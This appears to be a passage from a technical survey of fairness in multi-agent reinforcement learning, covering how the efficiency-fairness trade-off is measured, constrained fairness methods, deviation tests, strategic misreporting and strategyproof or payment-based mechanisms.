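### When the fair team collects more

The price of fairness can't be negative, because no joint policy has a higher total return than the one that maximizes it. Yet in several reported experiments, a team trained on a fair objective collected a higher total return than a team trained to maximize that total.

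The largest such difference is in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, where seven agents played CleanUp, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. One team trained on proportional fairness and another on total return, both for 300,000 time steps with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO.

By the end of training, the team trained on proportional fairness ate about 120 apples per episode, and its seven agents had similar shares. The team trained on total return ate about 40. Only two of its agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned the river or did nothing. Its Gini coefficient was near 0.8. The coefficient would have been 0.71 if the two harvesters had eaten equal amounts, so one of them probably ate most of the apples.

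Measured against this baseline, the price of fairness would be −200%. The fair policy's total of 120 apples shows that the team trained to maximize the total reached at most a third of the maximum, which is evidence that this training run failed. The result doesn't show that equality leaves the total undiminished, because nobody knows how many apples the best joint policy would collect. If the maximum were 150, for example, the fair policy would fall 20% short of it.

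The paper plausibly attributes the failure to the way total return mixes everyone's rewards. An agent that does nothing still gets credit for apples that others eat, so its reward has little to do with its own actions, and agents can get stuck in specialized roles. The paper also argues that proportional fairness avoids this problem because it divides the advantages by the agents' returns, which greatly reduces the weight of other agents' rewards. That can only be part of the explanation. When all seven returns are equal, the division scales every advantage by the same factor, so the others' rewards make up the same share of the signal as before. The weights favor an agent's own reward only when that agent has fallen behind.

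Dividing by the returns also changes the size of the learning signal relative to PPO's entropy bonus for random actions, so the two teams may have explored by different amounts. A run that divided the total by a constant would test this.

The gaps were much smaller in tests with stronger baselines. The paper suggests repeating the comparison with HAPPO, and Xu and colleagues did so in their later work on alpha-fair trust-region learning. In CleanUp, their fair algorithms collected hardly more apples than ordinary HATRPO and HAPPO. The earlier threefold advantage had almost disappeared, although episodes were also five times as long, so the baseline was not the only change. Equality may also reduce total return unusually little in this game. According to the February paper, apples grow back so fast that seven agents put little pressure on the supply.

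In another example, from work on inference-time alignment, Siddique and colleagues simulate one agent harvesting four crops that differ in value and in how fast they grow back. The objective is to balance the harvests. The table shows three standard algorithms, each in an ordinary version trained on the total, a version trained on Gini welfare, and a "shaped" version, in which a second network adjusts the ordinary policy's actions after training.

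| Method | Total | Lowest crop | Highest crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| PPO, Gini welfare | 483 | 52 | 203 |
| PPO, shaped | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| A2C | 600 | 0.01 | 600 |
| A2C, Gini welfare | 614 | 0.00 | 613 |
| A2C, shaped | 695 | 0.02 | 625 |
| DQN | 530 | 0.09 | 506 |
| DQN, Gini welfare | 619 | 0.05 | 559 |
| DQN, shaped | 639 | 0.22 | 574 |

Shaped PPO collected 15% more in total than ordinary PPO, so ordinary PPO can't have found the maximum, even though the total was its only objective. Siddique and colleagues conclude that the shaped policies are both fair and efficient, but all of them harvested almost none of their least harvested crop. Only PPO trained on Gini welfare produced a substantial harvest of every crop. Training A2C and DQN on Gini welfare apparently failed to find a balanced policy.

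The measured loss in total return also depends on the baseline. PPO trained on Gini welfare collected 31% less than ordinary PPO but 40% less than shaped PPO.

### How to report the trade-off

Experiments measure the loss in total return by comparing two trained policies, and both may be far from optimal. The measured loss is too low if training on the total fails, and too high if training on the fair objective fails. Both errors may affect the 40% loss for PPO with Gini welfare.

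A strong baseline is the best protection against the first error. Researchers should train several good algorithms on the total, tune them as much as the fair method, and use the largest total that any method reached as $T_{\max}$. They can also continue training the finished fair policy on the total. If its total then rises well above the original baseline's, the baseline was poor. In environments small enough to solve exactly, Ju and colleagues' method gives both the best fair policy and the best total, so no training error remains.

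A report should show both the total return and a measure of equality, because either can look good while the other is poor. In a resource-gathering task from Siddique and colleagues' work on Pareto-optimal policies, two baselines had a low coefficient of variation (CV) but performed badly overall. The method with the highest Gini welfare had a relatively high CV, partly because it collected more resources. A report also needs the lowest return to show whether the worst-off agent gained, which a lower CV doesn't guarantee.

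Papers should also state their formula for inequality. If one of four agents gets everything, the coefficient of variation (CV) is 1.73 with the population standard deviation and 2 with the sample standard deviation. In the crop simulation, PPO's harvest was almost entirely one crop, yet the published CV was 1.00, so it must be on another scale. The Gini coefficient's maximum depends on the number of agents, and is 0.86 for seven agents.

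Comparing total returns requires several independent training runs because the differences are often small. A2C's total return had a standard deviation of 156 over five runs, so its difference of 14 from the version trained on Gini welfare could easily be due to chance. A curve of the average over recent episodes isn't a substitute for repeated runs, since it gives little indication of how the result would change if training started again.

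Finally, one setting of the fairness parameter gives one point on a curve whose shape is unknown. Even several values of $\alpha$ may all select the same policy, as in the running example. *The Optimization Trilemma* (Nikolíc, Zuziak and Pournaras, 2026) provides an example of a thorough sweep, though in coordinated planning rather than reinforcement learning. Households or cyclists choose among prepared plans, and the objective is a weighted combination of the system's efficiency, the average discomfort and the inequality of discomfort. Varying the three weights in steps of 0.01 gave 5,151 combinations.

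For bike sharing, only 17 of the resulting solutions, or 0.33%, were Pareto efficient on the three goals. For each of the others, some alternative did at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. A researcher who tested a single combination would very probably have reported a trade-off that the system didn't have to make. A sweep of this size is practical for a planning algorithm, but for deep reinforcement learning, it is more realistic to test a few well-spaced values with several runs each.

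### A welfare parameter or a fairness constraint

The most common way to set the trade-off is to choose a parameter such as $\alpha$ before training. The parameter sets how much one agent's gain is worth compared with another's loss, but it doesn't determine how equal the outcome will be or how much the team will lose in total return, since both depend on the environment. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* treats this choice as a problem of its own and proposes choosing from a family of objectives according to the trade-off each one achieves.

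The alternative is to maximize the total subject to a minimum level of equality. *Jain's fairness index* is a common measure for this purpose:

$$F(w) = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The index is 1 when all the amounts $w_i$ are equal and $1/N$ when one agent has everything. Policies A, B and C have indices of about 0.66, 0.95 and 1. If a designer requires an index of at least 0.85, B and C qualify, and the designer chooses B because it has the larger total. A minimum of 0.6 would also allow A, and a minimum of 0.97 would leave only C.

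When equality requires giving up more total return, a welfare parameter allows less equality, while a constraint maintains the required level. In the radio channel example, suppose the slower user's rate falls from 9 to 1 while the faster user's stays at 10. Under proportional fairness, the slower user's return falls from 90% of the faster user's to 10%, and the loss relative to the largest total rises from 5% to 45%. Requiring an index of at least 0.85 guarantees the slower user about 41% of the faster user's return in both cases, but the loss rises from 3% to 72%. A designer who can accept only a limited loss could instead look for the fairest policy that keeps, say, 80% of the largest total. In the running example, that policy is B.

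### Adjusting the penalty during training

*AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur and colleagues, 2025) applies a constraint on Jain's index to the division of work. In this setting, all agents share one reward, so their returns are always equal, but they can complete different numbers of tasks. These numbers are the $w_i$ in the index.

The difficulty with a constraint is that ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a reward and has no way to enforce a minimum. Ekpo and colleagues therefore turn the constraint into a penalty whose size changes during training. If the index must be at least $\tau$, the agents receive the reward

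$$\tilde r = r - \mu\,\big(\tau - F(w)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is a multiplier that starts at zero. Training alternates between two steps. The agents improve their policies with $\mu$ fixed, and the program then measures how far the index was from $\tau$ and updates

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \eta \times \text{(average shortfall)}.$$

As in Nguyen and colleagues' method, the multiplier rises while the outcome is too unequal and falls once the team exceeds the requirement. In the experiments, $\eta$ was 0.01 and $\mu$ had to stay between 0 and 20. The designer chooses $\tau$ instead of having to guess the right penalty.

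Ekpo and colleagues prove that this procedure has a well-defined solution if the objective and the constraint are convex in the policy's parameters. They acknowledge that neural networks typically don't meet this condition, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

The test was a simulated hospital in which three agents with different skills had to revive a patient. They had to fetch a board and place it under the patient, do chest compressions, bring a breathing mask and give rescue breaths, in that order. All methods built on QMIX, and the table gives averages over five runs. "Satisfied" is the reported share of test episodes in which the index was at least $\tau$.

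| Method | Success | Jain's index | Final $\mu$ | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83% | 0.33 | 0 | – |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | 87% | 0.43 | 10 | – |
| Fixed penalty of 30 | 90% | 0.47 | 30 | – |
| Constraint, $\tau = 0.55$ | 93% | 0.60 | 3.6 | 100% |
| Constraint, $\tau = 0.65$ | 90% | 0.64 | 5.6 | 100% |
| Constraint, $\tau = 0.75$ | 90% | 0.67 | 7.4 | 99% |
| Constraint, $\tau = 0.85$ | 86% | 0.93 | 20 | 99% |

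Without a penalty, the index was about as low as it can be with three agents, so one agent did nearly all the work. The strictest constraint brought the team close to an equal division of work, and the success rate was no lower than without a penalty. Among the four constrained versions, success fell from 93% to 86% as $\tau$ rose. Requiring more equality may have caused this drop, but that is uncertain with five runs and standard deviations of two to four percentage points. The unconstrained team had the lowest success rate, so its rate can't be used to estimate the maximum.

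The claim that training almost always satisfied the constraint doesn't fit the other numbers. If 99% of episodes had an index of at least 0.75, the average would be at least 0.74, but it was 0.67. At $\tau = 0.65$, the average was 0.64, which is impossible if every episode met the requirement. The two columns must measure different things, such as the index at different times during the episode. Until the difference is explained, the average index is safer to rely on, and it was below the requirement in two of the four cases.

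At $\tau = 0.85$, the multiplier ended at its upper limit of 20 in every run, so the method was by then effectively using a fixed penalty of 20. Its index of 0.93 is surprising, because fixed penalties of 10 and 30 led to 0.43 and 0.47. Perhaps the baselines, which come from an earlier paper, penalize imbalance differently, or perhaps raising the penalty gradually helps the agents learn the task first. Training with a fixed penalty of 20 on the same index would distinguish between these explanations.

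### Choosing after training

A designer who sets $\alpha$ or $\tau$ in advance has to decide before seeing how much total return is lost by making returns more equal. It would be easier to compare several trained policies and then pick one. The direct way to get them is to train a separate policy for each setting, but this quickly takes a lot of compute.

Siddique and colleagues, in their work on Pareto-optimal policies, instead train one network that takes the welfare weights as an input. During training, the program draws weights at random and teaches the network to act well under each set. Afterwards, a user enters the weights they want and gets the matching policy without further training. The method deals with one agent and several objectives or users, so it would need a central controller to work for a team.

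Over five runs on the sea otter simulation, a small resource-gathering task and an advertising task with seven products, three versions of the method reached higher Gini welfare than three general methods for learning sets of policies. This mostly confirms that optimizing Gini welfare raises it, since the other methods don't aim for fairness. A more informative measure is *hypervolume*, which grows as a set of policies covers more and better combinations of returns. The version that could randomize its actions had a hypervolume about 39% higher than the best baseline in resource gathering. In the other two tasks it was only slightly ahead, by less than the variation between runs.

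Siddique and colleagues state that the best policy for Gini welfare always maximizes some fixed weighted sum of the returns, but this is true only if policies may randomize. Suppose two agents can get (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). With Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the equal split scores highest, at 4 against 3.33. No fixed weights make it the best choice, though, because with weights that sum to 1, either (10, 0) or (0, 10) scores at least 5. A coin toss between those two outcomes gives each agent 5 on average, which beats (4, 4) on Gini welfare and is also optimal under equal weights. Two of the three versions choose their actions deterministically, so the theory doesn't cover them.

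The other approach leaves a finished policy unchanged and corrects its actions as it runs. This is the shaping from the crop simulation. Siddique and colleagues train a second network, called QFair, on recorded episodes of the original policy. It takes the current state and the returns so far, and estimates how much each action would add to welfare by the end of the episode. The corrected probability of an action $a$ is proportional to

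$$\pi(a \mid s)\; e^{\,k\,\bar Q(s, R, a)},$$

where $\pi$ is the original policy, $R$ is the list of returns so far, $\bar Q$ is QFair's rescaled estimate and $k$ is the strength of the correction. At $k = 0$, the policy stays as it was. Suppose it chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second has an estimate that is higher by 2. At $k = 1$, the second action's probability rises to 45%, and at $k = 2$ to 86%. A designer can therefore change the trade-off from one day to the next by changing one number.

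In the sea otter simulation, the shaped policies had the lowest CV and the highest minimum population of all the methods tested, with competitive totals over 20 runs. In the crop simulation, they barely helped the least harvested crop. Two features of the method may explain this. If the original policy almost never takes an action, even a large correction leaves that action unlikely. QFair also estimates what happens if the agent makes one fair choice and then mostly returns to its old behavior. One step towards a distant crop is therefore worthless, because the agent would turn around before reaching it. In the otter simulation, by contrast, a single action is enough to protect a species.

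## Testing whether self-interested agents would keep to the fair policy

A designer who chooses a fair policy also assumes that the agents will follow it. This assumption is safe if the designer controls all of them, but an agent that pursues its own return may do better by acting differently, leaving the team, or giving false information. Some convergence proofs can hide this problem because they use "Nash equilibrium" for a property of the team's welfare, not of each agent's own return.

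### Two meanings of equilibrium

Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call the 4 the temptation and the 1 the sucker's payoff. Whatever the other agent does, defecting adds 1 to an agent's own payoff and subtracts 2 from the other's. Both agents still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

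The usual condition for a joint policy $\pi$ to be a Nash equilibrium, which *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* uses, concerns each agent's own return:

$$J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le J_i(\pi),$$

where $\pi_i'$ is any other policy for agent $i$ and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' policies. The condition that Xu and colleagues use for alpha-fair trust-region learning concerns the shared welfare $\phi$ instead:

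$$\phi\big(J(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})\big) \le \phi\big(J(\pi)\big).$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two definitions of equilibrium give opposite results. Under proportional fairness, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the shared objective because a defection lowers the product of the payoffs from 9 to 4. It is not an equilibrium of the agents' own returns, since the defector's payoff rises from 3 to 4. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of their own returns. It is not an equilibrium of the shared objective, because if one agent starts cooperating half the time, the expected payoffs change from (2, 2) to (1.5, 3) and their product rises from 4 to 4.5.

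Xu and colleagues argue that fairness makes cooperation sustainable by ensuring that every participant gains from it. Their theorem doesn't support this for agents with their own goals. In a prisoner's dilemma, both agents do better when both cooperate than when both defect, but each would do better still by defecting.

### The deviation test

To find out whether a trained policy is stable in the usual sense, a researcher can let one agent try to beat it:

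1. Train the team on the fair objective and measure every agent's return.
2. Freeze the policies of all agents except one.
3. Retrain that agent on its own reward alone.
4. Measure everyone's return again in new episodes, and repeat the test for each agent.

The rise in the retrained agent's return is its *deviation gain*. The researcher should report it together with the loss to each of the other agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain from leaving mutual cooperation is 1 and the other agent's loss is 2.

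Retraining one agent is easier than training a team. The frozen agents still react to what happens, but by fixed rules, so the retrained agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The result is only a lower bound on what the agent could gain. A large gain proves that the policy is unstable, but a small one may only mean that retraining failed. Using several algorithms helps, as does starting both from the fair policy and from scratch. Step 4 uses new episodes because measuring return on the same episodes used to pick the best retrained policy would overstate the gain.

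When a retrained agent earns more, the change in the other agents' rewards helps to explain why. If none of them loses, the original policy was probably badly trained. If they lose about as much as the retrained agent gains, it is gaining at their expense.

When four agents take turns of 25 steps on the shared resource square, the one with the first turn gains 760 by never leaving, and the other three lose 720 between them. The agent with the fourth turn must wait 75 steps before it can do the same, so it gains 685 and the others lose 648. Agents in different positions can gain different amounts by breaking the policy, so the test should cover all of them.

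The test doesn't detect groups of agents that could gain by deviating together. It also freezes the other agents' policies, so it doesn't show how they would respond if they could learn too. A deviation that benefits an agent under these conditions may stop benefiting it once the others adapt.

### How much altruism keeps cooperation stable

One way to measure a temptation is by how much an agent would have to care about the others to resist it. Suppose an agent maximizes its own payoff plus $\lambda$ times the other agent's payoff, where $\lambda$ is the *altruism weight*. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so it is worthwhile if $2\lambda \ge 1$, or $\lambda \ge 0.5$, whatever the other agent does.

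*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* replaces both payoffs with their logarithms to combine altruism with proportional fairness. An agent then maximizes $\log R_i + \lambda \log R_j$, where $R_i$ is its own payoff and $R_j$ the other's. Cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting if

$$(1+\lambda)\log 3 \;\ge\; \log 4 + \lambda \log 1,$$

which gives

$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{\log 4 - \log 3}{\log 3 - \log 1} \approx 0.26.$$

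At $\lambda = 0.2$, defecting scores 1.39 and cooperating scores 1.32. At $\lambda = 0.3$, cooperating scores higher, at 1.43. The threshold for cooperation is lower than with plain payoffs because a fall from 3 to 1 is much larger on a logarithmic scale than a rise from 3 to 4.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, which makes the lower threshold less useful than it looks. An agent that defects against a defector scores $(1+\lambda)\log 2$. If it cooperates instead, it gets 1 and the other gets 4, so it scores $\lambda \log 4$, or $2\lambda\log 2$, which is smaller for every $\lambda$ below 1. So if two agents with a weight of 0.9 start by defecting, neither gains by switching to cooperation alone. The paper doesn't count this as a failure, because it defines a game's altruism level as the lowest weight at which *some* equilibrium is socially optimal. With plain payoffs, mutual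 defection stops being an equilibrium as soon as $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5.

The threshold also depends on where the payoffs start. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves all the agents' gains and losses unchanged, but it raises the threshold to

$$\frac{\log 14 - \log 13}{\log 13 - \log 11} \approx 0.44.$$

The paper's definition of a fair altruistic game seems to avoid this problem by first subtracting the lowest possible payoff, but its threshold theorem omits this step. With the subtraction, the logarithm of the sucker's payoff would be minus infinity. Any positive weight would then make cooperation an equilibrium, but no weight would move an agent away from mutual defection.

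A further difficulty arises when the paper extends the idea from single-step games to reinforcement learning. The objective then takes the logarithm of each agent's *expected* return, so an agent can defect occasionally without reducing the other's average return to the sucker's payoff. If agent 1 defects with a small probability $p$ against a cooperator, the expected payoffs are $(3+p,\; 3-2p)$. When payoffs are nearly equal, the logarithm scales changes in both by about the same factor, so agent 1 benefits from occasional defection if $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the same threshold as with plain payoffs.

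| Agent's objective | Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at | Mutual defection stops being one above |
|---|---|---|
| Plain payoffs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logarithms of payoffs | 0.26 | 1 |
| The same, with 10 added to each payoff | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| The same, with the lowest payoff subtracted | any weight above 0 | never |
| Logarithms of expected payoffs | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row doesn't change if the designer adds 10 to every payoff. We can therefore infer little from the threshold of 0.26 about agents trained by the paper's learning algorithms.

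### Altruism weights in CleanUp

The same paper varied the altruism weight in CleanUp, its apple-harvesting game with seven agents. With its main algorithm, Fair MAPPO, every team learned to collect more apples, and the Gini coefficients ended between about 0.05 and 0.2. The team with a weight of 0.7 ate the most apples. The team with a weight of 0.2 ate fewer, which the paper attributes to nearly selfish agents coordinating less on cleaning. The fully altruistic team, with a weight of 1, ate the fewest apples and divided them least equally.

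This is surprising, because at a weight of 1 all agents pursue proportional fairness itself. If another team ate more apples and shared them more equally, it probably scored higher on proportional fairness too, so training at a weight of 1 must have missed the best policy. The paper suggests that each agent's learning signal contains too much of the others' rewards. When returns are equal, an agent's own reward makes up $1/(1+6\lambda)$ of its signal, which is 45% at a weight of 0.2, 19% at 0.7 and 14% at 1. The difference between 19% and 14% seems small for such an effect, so chance or the training settings may also have contributed.

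A second algorithm, Fair MAA2C, did best at a weight of 0.5, but its training was so unstable that the paper calls the results difficult to interpret. The paper compared proportional fairness with total return in the fully altruistic setting, so the comparison showed the fair objective at the weight where it was weakest.

The experiment shows which weights help agents learn, but not whether self-interested agents would keep to the resulting policy. The paper states that it has no proof of convergence to any kind of equilibrium. To test whether a self-interested agent would deviate, a researcher could freeze the policies of six agents from the team with a weight of 0.7 and retrain the seventh with only its own apples as reward. If that agent stops cleaning and eats more while the others keep the river clean, the fair policy depends on altruism that a self-interested agent wouldn't have.

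### Leaving the team

An agent may also compare its return with its *outside option*, the return it could get without the team. Proportional fairness selects policy B, which gives agent 1 a return of 7. If agent 1's outside option is worth 8, it leaves, even if it can't gain by deviating inside the team.

*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) calls a mechanism *individually rational* if an agent that reports truthfully is never worse off than if it had not taken part. Kandasamy, Sela and colleagues (2020) use this condition as their definition of fairness in *Online Learning Demands in Max-min Fairness*. In their setting, users are each entitled to a share of a resource and must do at least as well as they would with that share alone. For example, research groups at a university may buy a computer cluster together and receive shares in proportion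 to what they paid.

The simplest way to keep agent 1 in the team is to require that its expected return be at least its outside option of 8. If the team can follow A in some episodes and B in others, it must choose A at least 20% of the time to meet this minimum. At exactly 20%, the other two agents get expected returns of 5.2 and 3.4. This works only if agent 1 commits before it knows which policy comes next, because it would rather leave in the episodes that follow B.

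The alternative is *Nash bargaining*, which uses the outside options as the zero point and maximizes

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} (J_i - d_i),$$

where $d_i$ is agent $i$'s outside option. If the outside options of agents 2 and 3 are worth 0, the product is largest when the team follows A about 79% of the time.

| Treatment of agent 1's outside option | Share of policy A | Expected returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 14.5% | (7.7, 5.1, 3.6) |
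| Used as a minimum | 20% | (8.0, 5.2, 3.4) |
| Used as the zero point | 79% | (11.0, 5.8, 1.6) |

Under the minimum objective, agent 3 gives up about 0.2 to keep agent 1 in the team, while under Nash bargaining it gives up about 2. The difference arises because Nash bargaining maximizes the product of the agents' gains, which is very sensitive to the smallest gain. At a return of 8, agent 1's gain is close to zero, so by this measure it benefits least, even though its return is the highest.

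Nash bargaining reduces equality even when every agent would accept an equal division. Suppose two agents can divide 10 units in any way, and their outside options are worth 4 and 0. Both would accept 5. Nash bargaining first gives each agent the value of its outside option and then divides the remaining 6 units equally, so they gain equally from cooperation but end up with 7 and 3. That is reasonable if the outside option reflects something the agent contributes, such as the money a research group paid for the cluster. It is harder to defend if the outside option only reflects a stronger bargaining position.

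Sometimes no fair policy gives every agent enough to stay on the team. If agent 1 needs at least 8 to stay, a mixture of the three policies can give agent 3 at most 3.4. If agent 3 can get 3.5 elsewhere, one of them will leave.

A designer who uses outside options also needs to know what they are worth, and agents have a reason to exaggerate. In the division of 10 units, the agent whose outside option is worth 4 could claim it is worth 6, and would then get 8 units instead of 7.

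### False reports of returns

Training methods that rely on messages have a similar weakness. In SOTO, the method of Zimmer and colleagues, the weights depend on the returns that agents report to each other, so an agent benefits from under-reporting its return. Under Gini weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the best-off agent can raise its weight from 1/8 to 1/2 by reporting the lowest return. Under proportional fairness, an agent that halves its reported return doubles its weight.

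In the earlier example, an action has advantages of (+2, −0.5, −0.5) under policy A. The table shows how its weighted advantage changes with the return that agent 1 reports.

| Return reported by agent 1 | Gini welfare | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (true) | −0.125 | −0.417 |
| 5 | +0.188 | −0.183 |
| 3 | +0.188 | +0.083 |
| 0.9 | +0.813 | +1.639 |

Under Gini welfare, agent 1 can make the team learn the action by reporting a return just below agent 2's return of 6, while under proportional fairness it must report less than about 3.4. However, underreporting can never raise agent 1's weight above 1/2 under Gini welfare, whereas under proportional fairness the weight grows without limit as the reported return approaches zero.

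False advantages are at least as dangerous, and the formula does not limit how far an agent can exaggerate them. If agent 1 reports its return truthfully but claims an advantage of +20 instead of +2, the weighted advantage under Gini welfare becomes +2.125.

A designer could ask agents to report only their rewards and calculate returns and advantages from them, which would rule out inconsistent reports. Under proportional fairness, an agent would then gain nothing by changing the scale of its rewards, but it could still gain from other lies. In episodes of fixed length, for example, it could subtract the same amount from every reward, which would lower its return and leave its advantages unchanged. Agent 1 could halve its reported return this way and double its weight.

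If the designer can measure rewards directly, as in a simulator, agents can't lie about them. They may still be able to influence their weights by actually earning less for a while, but they give up reward to do so.

### Rules that make honesty the best choice

A rule is *strategyproof* if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied whether a learning system can be strategyproof. In their setting, several people compare pairs of outcomes, and a program estimates each person's reward function and trains one policy for the whole group.

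Their first result is that existing methods are not strategyproof, whether they maximize the sum or the smallest return. In their max-min example, the policy must choose between options X and Y. Person 1 values X at 1/2 and Y at 3/4, while person 2 values X at 1/2 and Y at 3/8. Max-min welfare selects X because its smallest value is 1/2, compared with 3/8 for Y. If person 1 pretends that X is worth 0, X's smallest value drops to 0, so the policy selects Y and person 1 gets 3/4. This is the same lie as posing as the poorest, except that person 1 claims to be poor only under the option they like less.

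Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one person's lie reduces total welfare from nearly its maximum to nearly zero and gains the liar almost nothing. The liar claims to care strongly about a feature of the outcome that actually matters to nobody, and the program then favors that feature at everyone else's expense.

Making the rule strategyproof can reduce welfare just as much. Without further assumptions, every strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, where $k$ is the number of people. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, when there are at least three options, a strategyproof voting rule either always selects one fixed voter's favorite or only ever chooses between the same two options. By a related theorem, strategyproof randomized rules can only be lotteries over such rules.

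Suppose each of $k$ people has a different favorite worth 1, all share a second choice worth almost 1, and every other option is worth almost nothing. A rule that follows one person selects that person's favorite, which gives the group an average of about $1/k$. If there are many options, a rule that considers only two of them will usually miss the shared second choice.

Kleine Buening and colleagues state this result for average welfare, but the example also applies to fair objectives. Max-min welfare, the certainty-equivalent form of alpha-fairness, and Gini welfare with weights that sum to 1 never exceed the average return. In this example, a strategyproof method therefore achieves at most about $1/k$ on each of them, while the common second choice achieves almost 1.

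The result is a worst case, and other work avoids it by restricting the problem or by charging agents for what they get. Kandasamy and colleagues study users who share one resource, each of whom can use only a limited amount. Their rule first satisfies users who need little, then divides the rest among the others in proportion to their entitlements. If four users with equal entitlements need 0.1, 0.28, 0.4 and 0.5 of the resource, they receive 0.1, 0.28, 0.31 and 0.31.

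The paper proves that this rule is strategyproof, meaning that no user can gain by lying about its needs. If the third user claims to need 0.9, it still gets 0.31. If the second user claims to need 0.5, it gets 0.3, which is 0.02 more than it can use, and the last two users lose 0.01 each. Users can safely be honest under this rule because they report how much they can use rather than how badly off they are.

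In many systems, users don't know how much they need. Kandasamy and colleagues therefore add a learning version, in which users report their workload and how well they were served after each round, and the program estimates their needs. Repeated reports give users more chances to manipulate the outcome, so this version's guarantees are weaker and hold only in the long run or with high probability.

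Kleine Buening and colleagues use a different restriction. Their program describes each person's preferences by a list of numbers, one for each feature of the outcome, and takes the median of each number across people instead of the average. A person who exaggerates can't move the median far. If the program had the exact reported numbers, this method would be fully strategyproof. Because it has to estimate them, a person can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons per person.

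The guarantee requires that a policy can set each feature independently of the others. This condition fails when people compete for one resource, since more for one person means less for another. The median also isn't fair in the sense of protecting the worst-off. If two people each value a feature at +1 and a third values it at −10, the median is +1, so the policy includes the feature even though the total is −8.

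Honesty is particularly hard to ensure under Nash welfare, the product of the agents' returns. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) proves that every rule that always maximizes this product is "obviously manipulable", even with three agents and four indivisible items. An obvious manipulation is a lie that gives the agent a better best case or a better worst case than telling the truth, so the agent can find it without predicting what others will report. The paper also shows that rules maximizing the sum of returns can avoid this weakness.

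Cole and colleagues restored honest reporting under proportional fairness by giving agents only part of their fair shares, as *Learning Payment-Free Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2023) discusses. Their method is exactly strategyproof but lowers both efficiency and Nash welfare. The 2023 paper trains a mechanism to find a better balance, allowing some incentive to lie in return for higher welfare.

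*Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation* (2019) achieves max-min welfare in equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee. Each agent reports what every agent wants, and loses part of its allocation for each other agent whose own report disagrees. Honesty is a good choice if the others are honest, but not regardless of what they report. Agents must also know one another's needs, which is unrealistic in many decentralized systems.

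Charging agents works well when the objective is the sum of returns. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each agent pays the amount by which its presence lowers the others' total. Its return after payment equals the team's total minus an amount it can't influence, so it does best when the program maximizes the true total. *Pessimism meets VCG* (2022) shows how to learn such a mechanism from recorded data, and *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022) proves that honesty becomes optimal in the long run when the program learns through interaction.

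*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* uses a simpler payment for agents that each request a fixed amount of a resource. An accepted agent pays the lowest value it could have reported and still been accepted. If that value is 6, an agent whose request is worth 10 pays 6 and gains 4, and claiming more than 10 changes nothing. An agent whose request is worth only 5 could be accepted by claiming 7, but it would pay 6 and lose 1. Honest reporting is optimal as long as a higher report never turns an acceptance into a rejection.

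These payment schemes maximize total value, and their guarantees don't carry over to fair objectives. The VCG argument works because an agent's own return plus the others' total is the sum that the program maximizes. A product or a Gini-weighted sum doesn't split this way. Payments also change who is badly off, so a fair objective would have to be based on what agents have left after paying.

Where no proof applies, a designer can extend the deviation test to messages by letting the retrained agent choose what to report as well as how to act. Its deviation gain then includes anything it can get by lying.

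## Arrangements that can hold self-interested agents to a fair outcome

If an agent gains by leaving the fair policy, a designer can try to remove that gain. In the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, defecting against a cooperator raises an agent's payoff from 3 to 4. A remedy must therefore reduce the payoff from defecting by at least 1, for example through later punishment, a payment to the other agent or a change in the defector's own reward.

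### Threats in repeated play

Suppose the two agents play the game again and again, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. If both always cooperate, each has a discounted return of $3/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that defects gets 4 once and 2 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 4 + \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is true when $\gamma \ge 1/2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, cooperating earns 30 and defecting 22. At $\gamma = 0.4$, defecting is slightly better, with 5.33 against 5.

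The discount factor can also stand for the probability that another round follows, and the threat works only if the agents don't know which round is the last. If they know the game ends after round 10, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Since they will defect in round 10 anyway, the threat to do so doesn't deter anyone in round 9, and the same reasoning applies back to round 1. This is a practical problem because most reinforcement learning experiments use episodes of fixed length.

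The *folk theorem* describes which outcomes threats of punishment can sustain. An agent's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it plays its best response. In this game the minmax payoff is 2, because an agent can guarantee itself at least that much by defecting. Under the theorem, any feasible pair of average payoffs for two agents can be an equilibrium outcome if each payoff exceeds that agent's minmax payoff and $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. With more agents, the theorem requires a further technical condition to ensure that the others are willing to carry out the punishment.

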